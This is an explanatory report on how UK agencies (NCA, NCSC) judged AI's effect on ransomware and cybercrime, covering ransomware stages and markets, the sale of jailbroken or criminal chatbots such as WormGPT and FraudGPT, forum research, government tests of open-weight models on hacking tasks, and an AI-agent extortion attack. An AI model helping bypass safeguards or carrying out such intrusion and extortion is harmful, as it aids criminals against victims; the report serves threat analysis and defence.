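# The UK National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre on AI, cybercrime and ransomware

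## What do the NCA and the NCSC do, and how does ransomware crime work?

The National Crime Agency (NCA) is the UK's law enforcement body for serious and organised crime. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, assesses cyber threats and advises the country on defending against them. On 24 January 2024, the NCSC judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that artificial intelligence (AI) "lowers the barrier for novice cyber criminals" trying to get into other people's systems and gather information. It added that this would likely contribute to the global threat from ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt or steal a victim's data and demand payment. James Babbage, the NCA's director general for threats, went further in the NCSC's announcement that day: "AI services lower barriers to entry, increasing the number of cyber criminals".

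The barrier to entry for a crime is the skill, money, language and contacts a person needs to commit it. Judging whether AI has lowered that barrier takes two kinds of knowledge, which is roughly why two agencies speak on the subject. The NCSC has the technical staff to assess whether AI helps someone break into a network, while the NCA deals with offenders and can assess whether more people are taking up the crime and who they are.

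### The two agencies

The NCA dates from 2013. It followed the Serious Organised Crime Agency (2006) and the National Criminal Intelligence Service (1992), and commentators greeted each of the three as a "British FBI", according to *Police Reform at a Glance* by the defence and security think tank RUSI. The NCA leads a network of more than 75 organisations, including police forces, regulators and intelligence agencies.

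The NCA's National Cyber Crime Unit (NCCU) leads the law enforcement response to cybercrime. William Lyne, the NCA's head of cyber intelligence, told Cybersecurity Magazine that the unit concentrates on "cyber-dependent" crime, offences that nobody could commit without a computer. Ransomware is his main example. "Cyber-enabled" crimes are older offences that technology makes quicker and more profitable.

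Arrests are difficult because many of the offenders live in Russia and other countries that do not cooperate with Western police. The NCCU therefore directs much of its effort at the services that criminals share. The NCA's *Cybercrime* page divides this criminal economy into five "pillars": infrastructure, financial services, initial access and compromise, marketplaces and forums, and UK victims. In 2023 the NCA worked with the FBI and German police to shut down Hive, a ransomware service that had extorted more than $100 million in two years. That February, the UK also imposed its first cyber sanctions, on seven Russians from the Conti and Trickbot group.

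The NCA's National Assessments Centre writes the National Strategic Assessment, a yearly public account of serious and organised crime. For the latest edition, *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026), the centre collected intelligence from January to December 2025 and used some material from as late as March 2026. The NCSC, police forces, banks, universities and technology companies contributed.

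The NCSC publishes guidance, backs a certification scheme called Cyber Essentials that covers basic protections, and warns organisations when the threat changes. It does not run criminal investigations. In 2026, for example, it urged organisations to act quickly because advanced AI was making weaknesses easier and faster to find and exploit, according to the NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*. Its judgements about attackers come from a team called NCSC Assessment, which combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources.

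The two agencies therefore study the same crime using different evidence. The NCA's evidence comes from its investigations. For instance, its officers traced a cryptocurrency wallet linked to the head of the Conti ransomware group and found about $95 million in it at a time when the rest of the group could not pay its wages. Such evidence is concrete but covers only the offenders the NCA pursues. Lyne also said that the police depend on private companies to understand online threats, but not to investigate drug trafficking. The NCSC's evidence is broader and better suited to forecasting, though outsiders cannot check the classified part.

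The NCSC contributes to the NCA's yearly assessment, and the NCSC's January 2024 announcement included NCA analysis. When the two agencies agree, it is probably partly because they share material.

The government plans to merge the NCA into a new National Police Service. The Home Office's January white paper, *From local to national* (2026), puts the transfer in the last phase of the reform, which ministers expect to reach early in the next Parliament. Responsibility for cybercrime would move at the same time. The plan still stood in November, when the Home Secretary described the new service in the Home Office's *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026) as the top layer of policing.

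### A ransomware attack, stage by stage

*Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a joint NCSC and NCA paper from September 2023, is the fullest official description of the crime. Early ransomware mostly locked single devices. In 2013 a criminal group built CryptoLocker, which combined strong encryption with cryptocurrency payments and so made ransomware a viable business. By 2018 the agencies were seeing attackers target the entire networks of large organisations, where a stoppage costs more and the ransom can be higher. Criminals then began stealing data as well and threatening to publish it. Some now skip the encryption, especially when they attack healthcare services and law firms, for which a data leak is worse than downtime.

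An attack starts with reconnaissance, the search for a way in. Criminals usually scan the internet for devices with known flaws rather than picking a victim first. When a manufacturer releases an important security update, other people study it to find the flaw it repairs, and in most cases a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) is widely available on criminal forums within a week. Many devices remain vulnerable after that. Months after Microsoft released a fix for its Exchange email servers in February 2023, about 700 of the servers in one tracking project, most of them in businesses, were still open to attack.

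Initial access is the first foothold in the victim's network. Attackers gain it through unpatched devices, guessed or reused passwords, or phishing, in which they send an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious file or website. The email often delivers a "stealer", malware that copies the passwords and cookies saved in a browser. Someone who buys the cookies can use them to imitate the victim's own computer and get past login checks.

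From that foothold the attacker spreads to other machines, which is called lateral movement. Attackers usually do this with legitimate tools, such as Cobalt Strike, which security professionals use to rehearse attacks, and free trials of ordinary remote-support software, so defenders cannot simply ban them. Once inside the important systems, the attacker copies out valuable data (exfiltration), then runs the ransomware, which encrypts files and usually deletes local backups. Many victims notice nothing until the ransomware runs.

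The attacker then extorts the victim by setting a short deadline and threatening to put the stolen data on a "leak site". Some attackers also try to frighten victims with the fines they could face under data protection law. An affiliate of the LockBit group tried this on Royal Mail, although the attack was already public and paying would not have ruled out a fine. If the victim pays, the criminals move the cryptocurrency through several exchanges in small amounts to hide its origin, then convert it into ordinary money.

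### Who sells what

One group can do all of this, but the NCSC and NCA describe a market in which different people perform each function and sell the result to whoever performs the next one. The agencies gave the prices below in 2023.

| Stage | What is for sale | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Commercial data on internet-connected devices | Not given |
| Initial access | Stealer malware | Hundreds to thousands of dollars a month |
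| Initial access | Stolen login details | Usually under $100 |
| Initial access | Tested entry to a company's network | Thousands of dollars |
| Initial access | Phishing campaigns; help in getting past extra login checks | Not given |
| Encryption | Ransomware source code | As little as $2,000, or free if leaked |
| Encryption and extortion | Ransomware-as-a-service | A share of the ransom |
| Payment | Laundering of cryptocurrency | Not given |

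Initial access brokers sell tested access to businesses. They buy stolen logins in bulk, check which ones work, and keep those that lead into businesses. They then look up each business's finances in sources such as Companies House and set the price accordingly.

Criminals get ransomware in several ways. Small groups with little skill tend to buy or copy existing code and adapt it. A few groups write their own and run the whole operation themselves. Conti mostly worked this way, and paid its operators a salary plus commission.

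The most common arrangement is ransomware-as-a-service, in which developers supply ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, for a fee or a share of the ransom. The affiliate gets a web portal for making customised copies, space on the leak site and often a channel for negotiating with the victim. Affiliates find their own way into victims' systems and do most of the work, so they keep most of the money. The developers' share had been about 45% and was falling in 2023 as more services competed. Under English law, supplying ransomware is an offence under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and using it is a separate offence under section 3 or 3ZA.

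The NCA prefers to attack shared services because taking down one ransomware brand does limited good when its affiliates can move to another. Lyne calls ransomware a product of the wider criminal market and points out that criminals use the same tools for email fraud against businesses.

### The barrier before AI

In his foreword to the September 2023 paper, Babbage wrote that specialisation, easy tools and online marketplaces had "lowered barriers to entry". Tom Tugendhat, then security minister, wrote that because of ransomware-as-a-service "an advanced knowledge of computing is no longer needed". Neither man mentioned AI at the time, though Babbage used nearly the same words about it four months later. The paper's account of the market does not depend on AI. A newcomer could already rent the malware, buy the access and leave the laundering to someone else. The attacks were seldom sophisticated,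 and the agencies blamed most incidents on poor basic security, such as missing updates or weak passwords. They thought that fixing these would interrupt most attacks.

Some of the barrier remained, though. Groups that bought ransomware code often lacked the contacts to join the more profitable services, and were less likely to get large ransoms from big companies. Affiliates needed enough skill to take over a network once inside, and few victims paid. Police videos of arrests in Russia tend to show small, untidy flats, which suggests that most people in the trade do not get rich.

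The claim about AI should be judged against what a beginner could already buy. Analysts call the extra capability an attacker gains from AI "uplift". If a chatbot writes a phishing email that a phishing service would have sent for a modest fee, the uplift is small. It would be larger if AI supplied something that criminal services provide poorly or not at all, such as the skill to move through an unfamiliar network.

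### How to read the official judgements

Both agencies express likelihood with the probability yardstick, a fixed scale that ties phrases to percentages. Intelligence analysts prefer words to exact figures because most of their judgements do not rest on numerical data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these approximate ranges:

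| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

"Realistic possibility" is easy to misread, because it means that the analysts think something is somewhat less likely than not. When the NCSC wrote that better access for novices would "likely" contribute to the ransomware threat, it left roughly a 25 to 45% chance that this would not happen.

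Probability is also separate from confidence. Analysts can rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, depending on how good their information is, how rigorously they examined it and how fast the subject is changing. They can judge an event "highly likely" even when the evidence is thin. The NCSC's January 2024 assessment has yardstick phrases throughout but no confidence ratings, so readers cannot tell which of its judgements had the firmest support.

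The NCA also distinguishes threat from harm. Threat combines offenders' intent, capability and opportunity, while harm is the damage done. For 2025, the NCA recorded more harm from cybercrime, because of a small number of very costly attacks on British companies, but no overall change in threat. It found intent steady and overall capability no higher, while opportunity kept growing as people and businesses came to rely more on the internet. The claim that AI lowers the barrier to entry is mainly about capability, so the amount of harm in a single year is weak evidence for or against it.

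A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to write, summarise, translate and produce computer code. A jailbroken model is one whose safeguards someone has bypassed, so that it answers requests it is meant to refuse. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are public. Misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026 as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

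## What did the two agencies say about AI in January 2024?

The NCSC's assessment of 24 January 2024 is mostly a forecast of how attackers would use AI. The NCSC wrote of "the next two years" in some places, "to 2025" in others and eighteen months in one, so its judgements cover periods ending at different times between the start of 2025 and January 2026. The main judgements, given below, often refer to social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away access or information.

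| Judgement | Yardstick term |
|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years | Almost certain |
| AI makes reconnaissance and social engineering more effective, more efficient and harder to detect | Almost certain |
| Attacks on the UK will do more damage, because attackers can analyse stolen data faster and train AI on it | Almost certain |
| Criminal and commercial markets will make better, AI-enabled capability available | Almost certain |
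| Only attackers with good training data, expertise and resources will manage the more sophisticated uses | Highly likely |
| Better access for novices will contribute to the global ransomware threat over the next two years | Likely |
| Attackers will achieve the more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely |
| AI lowers the barrier for novices to gain access and gather information | None |
| Attackers of every type and skill level already use AI to some degree | None |

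The NCSC did not attach a yardstick term to its claim about the barrier. It stated the claim in the present tense, as a fact about January 2024, and gave no case or figure. Any evidence may be in the classified material. *Hacking with AI* (2024), a report from DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reached conclusions close to most of the NCSC's but pointed out that the public version of the NCSC's assessment did not explain the reasoning in detail.

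The forecast also assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, meaning an advanced system that changes society, such as one that learns to outdo people at most intellectual work. The NCSC warned that a breakthrough could change the outlook for malware and for zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. It gave no probability for the assumption, so "almost certain" here means almost certain if no breakthrough came. The NCSC expected defenders to offset some of the effect by using AI themselves, and said more research was needed to work out how much.

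### Training data as the limit

The NCSC thought that most attackers would struggle to use AI for anything advanced because they lacked the data to train it. It thought only a model trained on good examples of exploits could produce malware that gets past security filters. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states had stored enough malware to train such a model. It thought established criminal groups were likely to have enough data and money to benefit modestly from AI.

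In *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, a paper for the Alan Turing Institute, Mercer and Watson (2024) explained why such data is scarce. Good public collections of malicious code are rare, partly because sharing it is legally and ethically risky. An exploit can also sell for up to $7 million, which gives its owner a strong reason to keep it secret. Models therefore learn mostly from simpler, more common examples. Mercer and Watson cite the NCSC for part of this argument, so their paper is not fully independent evidence for the agency's view.

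The NCSC did not expect the limit to last. It judged that attackers would almost certainly get better training data as they stole more of it, and that there was a realistic possibility that data, expertise and money would matter less as better models spread. For simple work such as targeted phishing, public models had already largely removed attackers' need to build their own.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that only a model trained on malware can produce good malware. A model that was very good at programming might be able to do it without that training, a possibility the argument partly excluded by assuming there would be no breakthrough.

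### Who gains what

The NCSC sorted attackers into three classes and estimated how much AI would help each of them over two years.

| Activity | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Organised crime groups, companies selling to states, other capable states | Highly capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Uplift | Moderate | Moderate |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Significant (from low base) | Uplift | Uplift |
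| Tools (malware, exploits) | Moderate (from low base) | Minimal | Realistic possibility of uplift |
| Lateral movement | None | Minimal | Minimal |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The grades in the NCSC's key run from minimal to moderate uplift, then plain "uplift", then significant uplift. The NCSC did not define the size of any step. "Realistic possibility of uplift" is not on the scale because it describes a probability. The NCSC also used the grades a little loosely. In the text, it wrote that most companies selling to states would get "moderate" uplift in social engineering and exfiltration, but the table lists plain "uplift" for both, though the text covers eighteen months and the table two years.

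Suppose a novice with poor English wants to extort money from a British accountancy firm. AI can collect the names of staff and clients from public sources (rated by the NCSC as uplift) and write a fluent email that seems to come from one of those clients (significant uplift). It might also produce some simple code (moderate uplift), although the novice could buy ransomware for $2,000 anyway. If someone at the firm opens the attachment, the novice gains access to one computer and must then take over the network. The NCSC expected AI to give no help with that step.

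DFRLab was slightly less strict about this stage. In June 2023, its researchers had four people, three of whom had never written code, play hacking games using either ChatGPT or Google. ChatGPT quickly gave them basic commands, such as those for searching files. It was less useful when they had to use a login they had found to reach another server, and one participant lost more than an hour because of a wrong answer. The researchers concluded that novices might gain a slight benefit in moving through a network. A test of four people with a 2023 chatbot is weak evidence, but it suggests why a beginner might break into a network and then struggle to move through it.

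A novice who gets a login but can't take the attack further can still sell it to an initial access broker. This fits the NCSC's forecast that novices would compromise more devices and accounts. The NCSC did not forecast that they would carry out whole ransomware attacks.

An organised group attacking the same firm gets moderate uplift from AI in choosing targets and more than that in phishing, but little in malware or lateral movement, where it already has tools and experienced people. The other large gain comes once the group is inside, when AI can quickly summarise the firm's files and pick out the ones worth stealing, such as a rich client's tax affairs, so that the group can demand more money. DFRLab complained that the NCSC had not specified how AI would improve exfiltration. The NCSC did explain how AI would help attackers choose what to take, but not how it would help them get the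 data out unnoticed.

The table stops at exfiltration. It has no rows for encrypting the files, negotiating or laundering the ransom.

### From better phishing to more ransomware

The NCSC argued that AI would add to the ransomware threat because it helps criminals write better phishing messages, and phishing is an important source of the initial access that ransomware attackers need. The NCSC rated this conclusion only "likely" (55 to 75%), but it was almost certain (95% or more) that cyber attacks in general would grow in volume and impact.

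The NCSC did not explain the gap, but its joint paper with the NCA four months earlier suggests some reasons. Phishing is only one way in, and the number of stolen logins for sale was rising. The agencies wrote that the vast majority of ransomware incidents began with criminals gaining access on a large scale and choosing suitable victims later. If access was already plentiful, more of it would not necessarily lead to many more attacks, because criminals still have to take over the network. But AI could help with more than phishing. The NCSC thought it highly likely that AI would speed up the search for vulnerable devices, leaving organisations less time to install security updates.

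"Contribute" is also a weak word, because a few extra attacks would make the forecast true, and the NCSC gave no figure for how many to expect. It said that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had learned to use AI effectively. This is a poor test, because attacks can increase for other reasons and were already rising before the forecast period began. British organisations suffered 874 ransomware attacks in the first three quarters of 2023, against 739 in the whole of 2022, according to official figures in The Record's *British intelligence warns AI will cause surge in ransomware volume and impact*.

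The NCSC dropped the word "likely" in its announcement, writing that better access and better targeting "will contribute" to the ransomware threat. It also included ransomware among the attacks that would almost certainly increase. The Record then applied "almost certain" to ransomware and called it the highest confidence rating, though the phrase expresses probability, not confidence.

Other officials had already gone further than the assessment before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* judged that generative AI would almost certainly keep lowering barriers for less sophisticated attackers. It also judged that criminals were highly likely to use generative AI to make several crimes, including ransomware, more frequent and more sophisticated.

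### Would AI help novices with malware?

The assessment's sixth paragraph seems to contradict its table. In the paragraph, the NCSC wrote that developing malware and exploits would continue to depend on human expertise, so any limited uplift would highly likely go only to attackers who were already capable. But in the table, it rated the uplift in tools as moderate for novices and minimal for organised groups.

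The words "from low base" probably explain part of this. Someone who has never written a program but can now produce a crude script has improved a lot, even if the script is no threat to a well-run company. In March 2023, two NCSC technical directors, David C and Paul J, wrote in *ChatGPT and large language models* that they thought language models were suited to simple tasks and mainly saved time for experts, who could check the output. They saw a "low risk" of a less skilled attacker writing highly capable malware. Mercer and Watson agreed that AI makes it easier to write malicious software, but found that the quality still depends on the user's expertise.

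The NCSC may also have been counting tools that novices buy. The sixth paragraph is about developing malware, but the NCSC was also almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. This reading fits the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, which expected skilled criminals to offer AI tools as a service and so give novices an uplift "from a low base". Neither explanation fully resolves the apparent contradiction, because the NCSC never said whether the table measured what attackers could make or what they could obtain.

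For ransomware, the contradiction matters less than it seems to, because a lack of malware was not the main thing keeping novices out. Ransomware is on sale, and the NCSC and NCA say it is not technically difficult to write.

### What the NCA added

The NCA's views appeared in the NCSC's announcement, mostly in a statement by James Babbage. According to his official NCA biography, Babbage joined the agency in June 2023 after nearly 30 years at GCHQ, and his responsibilities included the NCCU.

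Babbage said the ransomware threat was likely to increase "in the coming years" as criminals exploited advances in AI. He said AI services would bring in more criminals and improve the scale, speed and effectiveness of the methods criminals already used. He added that AI was particularly likely to affect fraud and child sexual abuse.

The NCA also reported that criminals had begun to offer "GenAI-as-a-service". It thought another kind of cybercrime was unlikely to replace ransomware in 2024, because ransomware paid well and had an established business model. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a 25 to 35% chance. That seems high for such an established trade, so the NCA may have been using the word in its everyday sense.

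The two agencies' statements differed somewhat in scope. The NCSC covered only cyber attacks, but by every kind of attacker, including states. Babbage focused on criminals, and on crimes well outside the NCSC's assessment. His forecast is also harder to check, because it refers to the "coming years" with no end date, while the NCSC gave a loose time period.

Babbage was more confident than the NCSC about the number of offenders, saying without qualification that AI was increasing it. The NCSC forecast more compromised accounts, which could come from the same number of people each doing more. The NCA is better placed to know whether new people are taking up the crime, but the announcement contains no count of offenders. Babbage cited the NCSC's report for the likely increase in ransomware, so his statement does not independently confirm that forecast.

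### The objection that ransomware already worked

The statement by Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, was more cautious than the rest of the announcement. She called the use of AI in cyber attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary". She said AI would enhance existing threats such as ransomware but would not transform the risks in the near term.

Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, thought that the NCSC was still overstating the threat from AI. In Computer Weekly's *AI will heighten global ransomware threat, says NCSC*, Kolochenko said that most criminal groups had used some form of AI for years, so language models were unlikely to revolutionise their work. The models could write phishing emails and primitive malware, but they could not set up servers that withstand abuse complaints, or launder a ransom. Kolochenko also said that ransomware was already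 a mature and efficient industry. In TechFinitive's *UK law enforcement agency issues warning about AI-aided ransomware*, Kolochenko said that ransomware-as-a-service had existed for years, and that newcomers who relied on AI without technical skills or laundering contacts would probably fail and be arrested.

The two sides agree on some of this. Cameron had also said that AI would not be revolutionary, and the NCSC never claimed that AI could host servers or launder money. Novices do not need AI for those jobs because they can buy the services from other criminals, including "bulletproof" hosting, which sellers advertise as resistant to police takedowns. An efficient criminal industry can also make good use of extra access, since a newcomer with a working login can quickly find a buyer who knows how to exploit it. The prediction about arrests looks optimistic, because many offenders live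 where Western police cannot arrest them.

Kolochenko's point about the existing market is harder to answer, because that market leaves less for AI to add. The NCSC's judgement is compatible with it, since the agency forecast only that AI was likely to contribute to the threat. The point is a stronger objection to Babbage's claim. If people could already rent most of what they needed, it is not obvious that many were staying out of cybercrime because they lacked a chatbot.

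## What has the NCA said about AI tools sold to criminals, and what do these tools do?

James Babbage's claim that AI services were bringing new people into cybercrime depends on beginners being able to get useful AI tools. These could be ordinary chatbots or criminal AI tools, meaning products built, altered or resold for use in crime. The NCA has referred to criminals' use of AI, and to the sale of criminal AI tools, several times since 2023, but only in general terms.

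### The public record

Graeme Biggar, the NCA's director general, said at RUSI in October 2023 that criminals were already "using AI to code ransomware", and to make indecent images of children and write fraud scripts. The NCA's transcript, *DG NCA Graeme Biggar delivers RUSI's 4th Annual Security Lecture*, includes no cases or named tools to support this.

In the NCSC's January 2024 announcement, the NCA said its analysis suggested that cyber criminals had started to develop their own generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) and to offer "GenAI-as-a-service" to anyone willing to pay. The term copies "ransomware-as-a-service", and the NCSC compared the two trades.

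In the 2026 National Strategic Assessment, the NCA judged it highly likely that, over the next five years, crime-as-a-service providers would increasingly let low-skilled offenders use advanced technologies such as AI. Crime-as-a-service is the online sale of tools and support that let people without technical skills carry out sophisticated attacks, as the accountancy body ICAEW explains in *How AI is making Crime as a Service more dangerous than ever* (2026). The NCA had said two years earlier that the trade had begun, so any growth would make the forecast true.

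The NCA also listed what criminals currently buy online, but included no AI products. The National Assessment Centre (2026) gave a similar list in its fraud assessment that March, again without AI products. However, it thought it highly likely that language models used alongside phishing kits were causing significant growth in phishing. Its source was an apparently internal NCA paper, *Update on the Threat from Generative AI Enabled Fraud*, which it cited by reference number.

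The NCA did not name an AI product sold to criminals in any of these statements, or publish a count of products, sellers or buyers. It may have good reasons, since naming a tool advertises it and could reveal an investigation. But outsiders cannot tell how many such services the NCA had seen in January 2024, or whether its officers had tested any of them.

The NCCU has added little in public. Any statement by its head, Paul Foster, about jailbroken models or the AI tools sold on forums is hard to find. The National Crime Agency's cybercrime page mentions only that he discussed the most prominent threats in an ITN Business programme.

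The NCSC gave a fuller account of the trade in May 2025. It thought skilled criminals were highly likely to focus on getting around the safeguards on existing AI models and on commercial tools for testing a network's defences, to sell the results as a service. It expected novices to use these services for opportunistic information gathering and disruption, and did not mention ransomware.

The NCA and the NCSC seem to have had different kinds of business in mind. The NCA wrote about criminals developing generative AI, though that could include altering someone else's model. The NCSC was almost certain that, apart from the most capable states, most groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Most of the evidence fits the NCSC's description better.

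### What is for sale

The most ambitious product is a model tuned for crime. Criminals cannot afford to build a leading model from scratch, so a seller would take an open-weight model and train it further on material such as malware or scam messages. The result should draw on more information about crime than an ordinary chatbot and refuse fewer requests.

Reselling access to a jailbroken commercial model takes less work. The customer uses the seller's website or Telegram channel, but the answers come from a well-known company's model whose safeguards the seller has found a way around. The company can put the seller out of business by closing the seller's accounts or fixing the weakness that allows the jailbreak. Some sellers skip the jailbreak and just sell stolen or cut-price accounts.

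A seller can also run an open-weight model on private computers and charge for access. The developer cannot withdraw the model, and the seller can often remove its safeguards. But the seller has to pay for the hardware, and open-weight models have generally been weaker than the best commercial ones.

The two most famous tools, WormGPT and FraudGPT, date from 2023. The Dutch internet registry SIDN, in *Internet crooks and hackers using AI to aid malicious activities*, described both as chatbots trained specifically for developing attacks and malware. Other sellers later used the same names for different products. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks found jailbroken versions of popular AI models on sale as WormGPT and FraudGPT for up to $5,000, according to SC Magazine UK's *Jailbroken AI Tools sold on BreachForums*. In 2026, the security company Rapid7 described FraudGPT as a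 basic "wrapper", a thin layer of software around jailbroken commercial models.

### What sellers promise and what buyers get

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reproduces an advert from early 2023 for a chatbot that would supposedly let anyone commit crimes from home without being traced. The listed features were more modest, including fast replies, no limit on length and the option to save answers as a text file.

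The people behind another much-reported criminal chatbot soon withdrew it. In a forum post from spring 2024, users who said they were its developers called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They had used GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model that anyone could download, and said that people could get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. They were complaining about press coverage, so they had a motive to play the product down, but sellers do not usually tell customers that they could have got the same thing for free.

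There are few independent tests of these tools. Hughes and colleagues describe one from 2023, in which Lin and colleagues examined 212 services selling jailbroken models and found that they relied on eight underlying systems. The researchers used them to produce basic exploit code, phishing emails and phishing websites. Some of the products therefore worked, at least for simple jobs, but there was much less variety than the number of sellers would suggest. Rapid7 found little independent confirmation of what GhostGPT, a newer tool sold through Telegram, could do.

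### What forum users said

Hughes and colleagues, at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, looked for evidence from the customers. They did a keyword search of CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels over more than 15 years, and found 808,526 threads. They then dropped those started before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. This sample was much smaller than the full collection, although Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools* gives the impression that they analysed all of the posts.

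Software sorted these threads into 122 topics, and the researchers identified 11 as being about AI. Two researchers then studied 3,203 threads closely. They had chosen 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and a language model had picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about "vibe coding", describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random threads mattered because the ones the model picked made vibe coding look far more common than it was.

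People showed plenty of interest in what the researchers call "Dark AI", such as WormGPT, but little sign of using it. They asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted chats with the tool that covered crime in general terms. Many reviewers said the tools were not very useful. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used one to learn hacking or make a working program. People discussed WormGPT in fewer than 25 threads at any one time.

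From early 2024, users talked less about these products and turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. By the end of that year they were complaining that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within about a week. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally critical of the AI industry, were somewhat surprised to conclude that its safeguards were slowing criminals down.

Skilled offenders got more out of AI than beginners did. People who could already program saved time on routine code and could spot and correct the AI's mistakes. Beginners often did not know what to ask for or which part of the program had broken. They also had an easier option, because the forums were full of ready-made scripts that worked. The researchers found no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model.

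AI had made more difference to crimes that were already heavily automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. In 2023, one seller offered AI-generated nude pictures of any woman the customer chose, at $1 each. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of such services, since a rise might show that safeguards were making the pictures harder to produce.

The researchers' evidence is limited because they sampled forums open to anyone, not private groups, and deliberately excluded serious organised crime and states. Someone with a profitable method might also keep quiet about it. The researchers respond that a useful tool would soon have led to a trade in guides and add-ons on the forums, as earlier tools did, and they found hardly any. That argument is reasonable, but it is weaker if the trade has moved to Telegram or Discord, as they accept it may have.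 These gaps matter a lot for judging what an established ransomware group does with AI, but less for Babbage's claim about newcomers, because many beginners start on open forums.

### Has the market changed since?

The study's data stop in December 2025. Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon, a former deputy cyber director at the FBI, told a conference in June 2026 that posts about AI crime tools had risen from 38 in December to 1,486 in February. Her team had looked at 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five specialised markets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. Most of the goods were jailbroken or stolen AI services, with prices starting at 10 cents for a stolen ChatGPT account. Sellers also offered voice and video fakes for getting past identity checks, and a call centre system that worked in 25 languages and added background office noise. Many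 sellers had free versions and used Telegram bots to handle orders.

A 39-fold rise in two months is hard to trust because Halcyon sells protection against ransomware, and it counted posts, not sales or crimes. Bots can also post the same advert many times. Still, the prices suggest that cost is no longer much of an obstacle to trying one of these tools.

Meredith Burkart also described underground markets selling jailbroken models, home-made models and tools for launching sophisticated attacks, in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026). Burkart works for Halcyon too, so this is not separate confirmation. ReliaQuest, another security company, came closer to the conclusion of Hughes and colleagues. Its *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* reported that most forum users were trying to misuse existing models because this was cheaper, faster and more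 reliable than building their own.

Firmer evidence that the models themselves have improved comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI. AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking tasks as the best closed models (those available only through their developers) from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

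In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and stalled at around step 11. A full-length attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model. Safeguards on the open-weight models barely hindered the testers.

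The simulated attacks begin after the attacker has gained a foothold, so they test the ability to move through a network. In January 2024, the NCSC expected AI to give novices no help at this stage. But the networks had no active defenders and AISI's experts ran the tests, so a beginner with the same model might do much worse.

AISI's results still undermine part of the forum study. Hughes and colleagues found that safeguards worked partly because forum users thought the models they could run themselves were slow and far less useful. That is less true if an open-weight model is only a few months behind. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios that hackers still mostly used Claude and ChatGPT, because open-weight models demand technical expertise and computing power. A criminal service could provide both, which would make it more useful to beginners than WormGPT was.

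The finding that AI mainly helps skilled offenders has held up better. Halcyon counted posts and AISI tested models, but neither examined whether beginners who bought these tools went on to commit crimes with them. Hughes and colleagues pointed to the weakness of the models, but they also argued that coding was no longer the main obstacle in cybercrime and that running a criminal business took other skills, which offenders would still need even with a better chatbot.

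Hughes and colleagues used the term "crime-gang-in-a-box" for a possible tool that would carry out a whole crime, and found almost no discussion of it on the forums. In mid-2026, the security company Sysdig reported an attack it called JadePuffer, in which a single hacker used AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, to write exploit code, steal data and negotiate with the victim. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills might be able to do the same. Walton was more doubtful, because the victim's data had not been encrypted in a recoverable way, so paying would not have restored it. The AI may also have invented the Bitcoin address, in which case the attacker might not have received the money. Axios did not report that the hacker had bought a criminal AI tool.

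### The proposed AI Crime Taskforce

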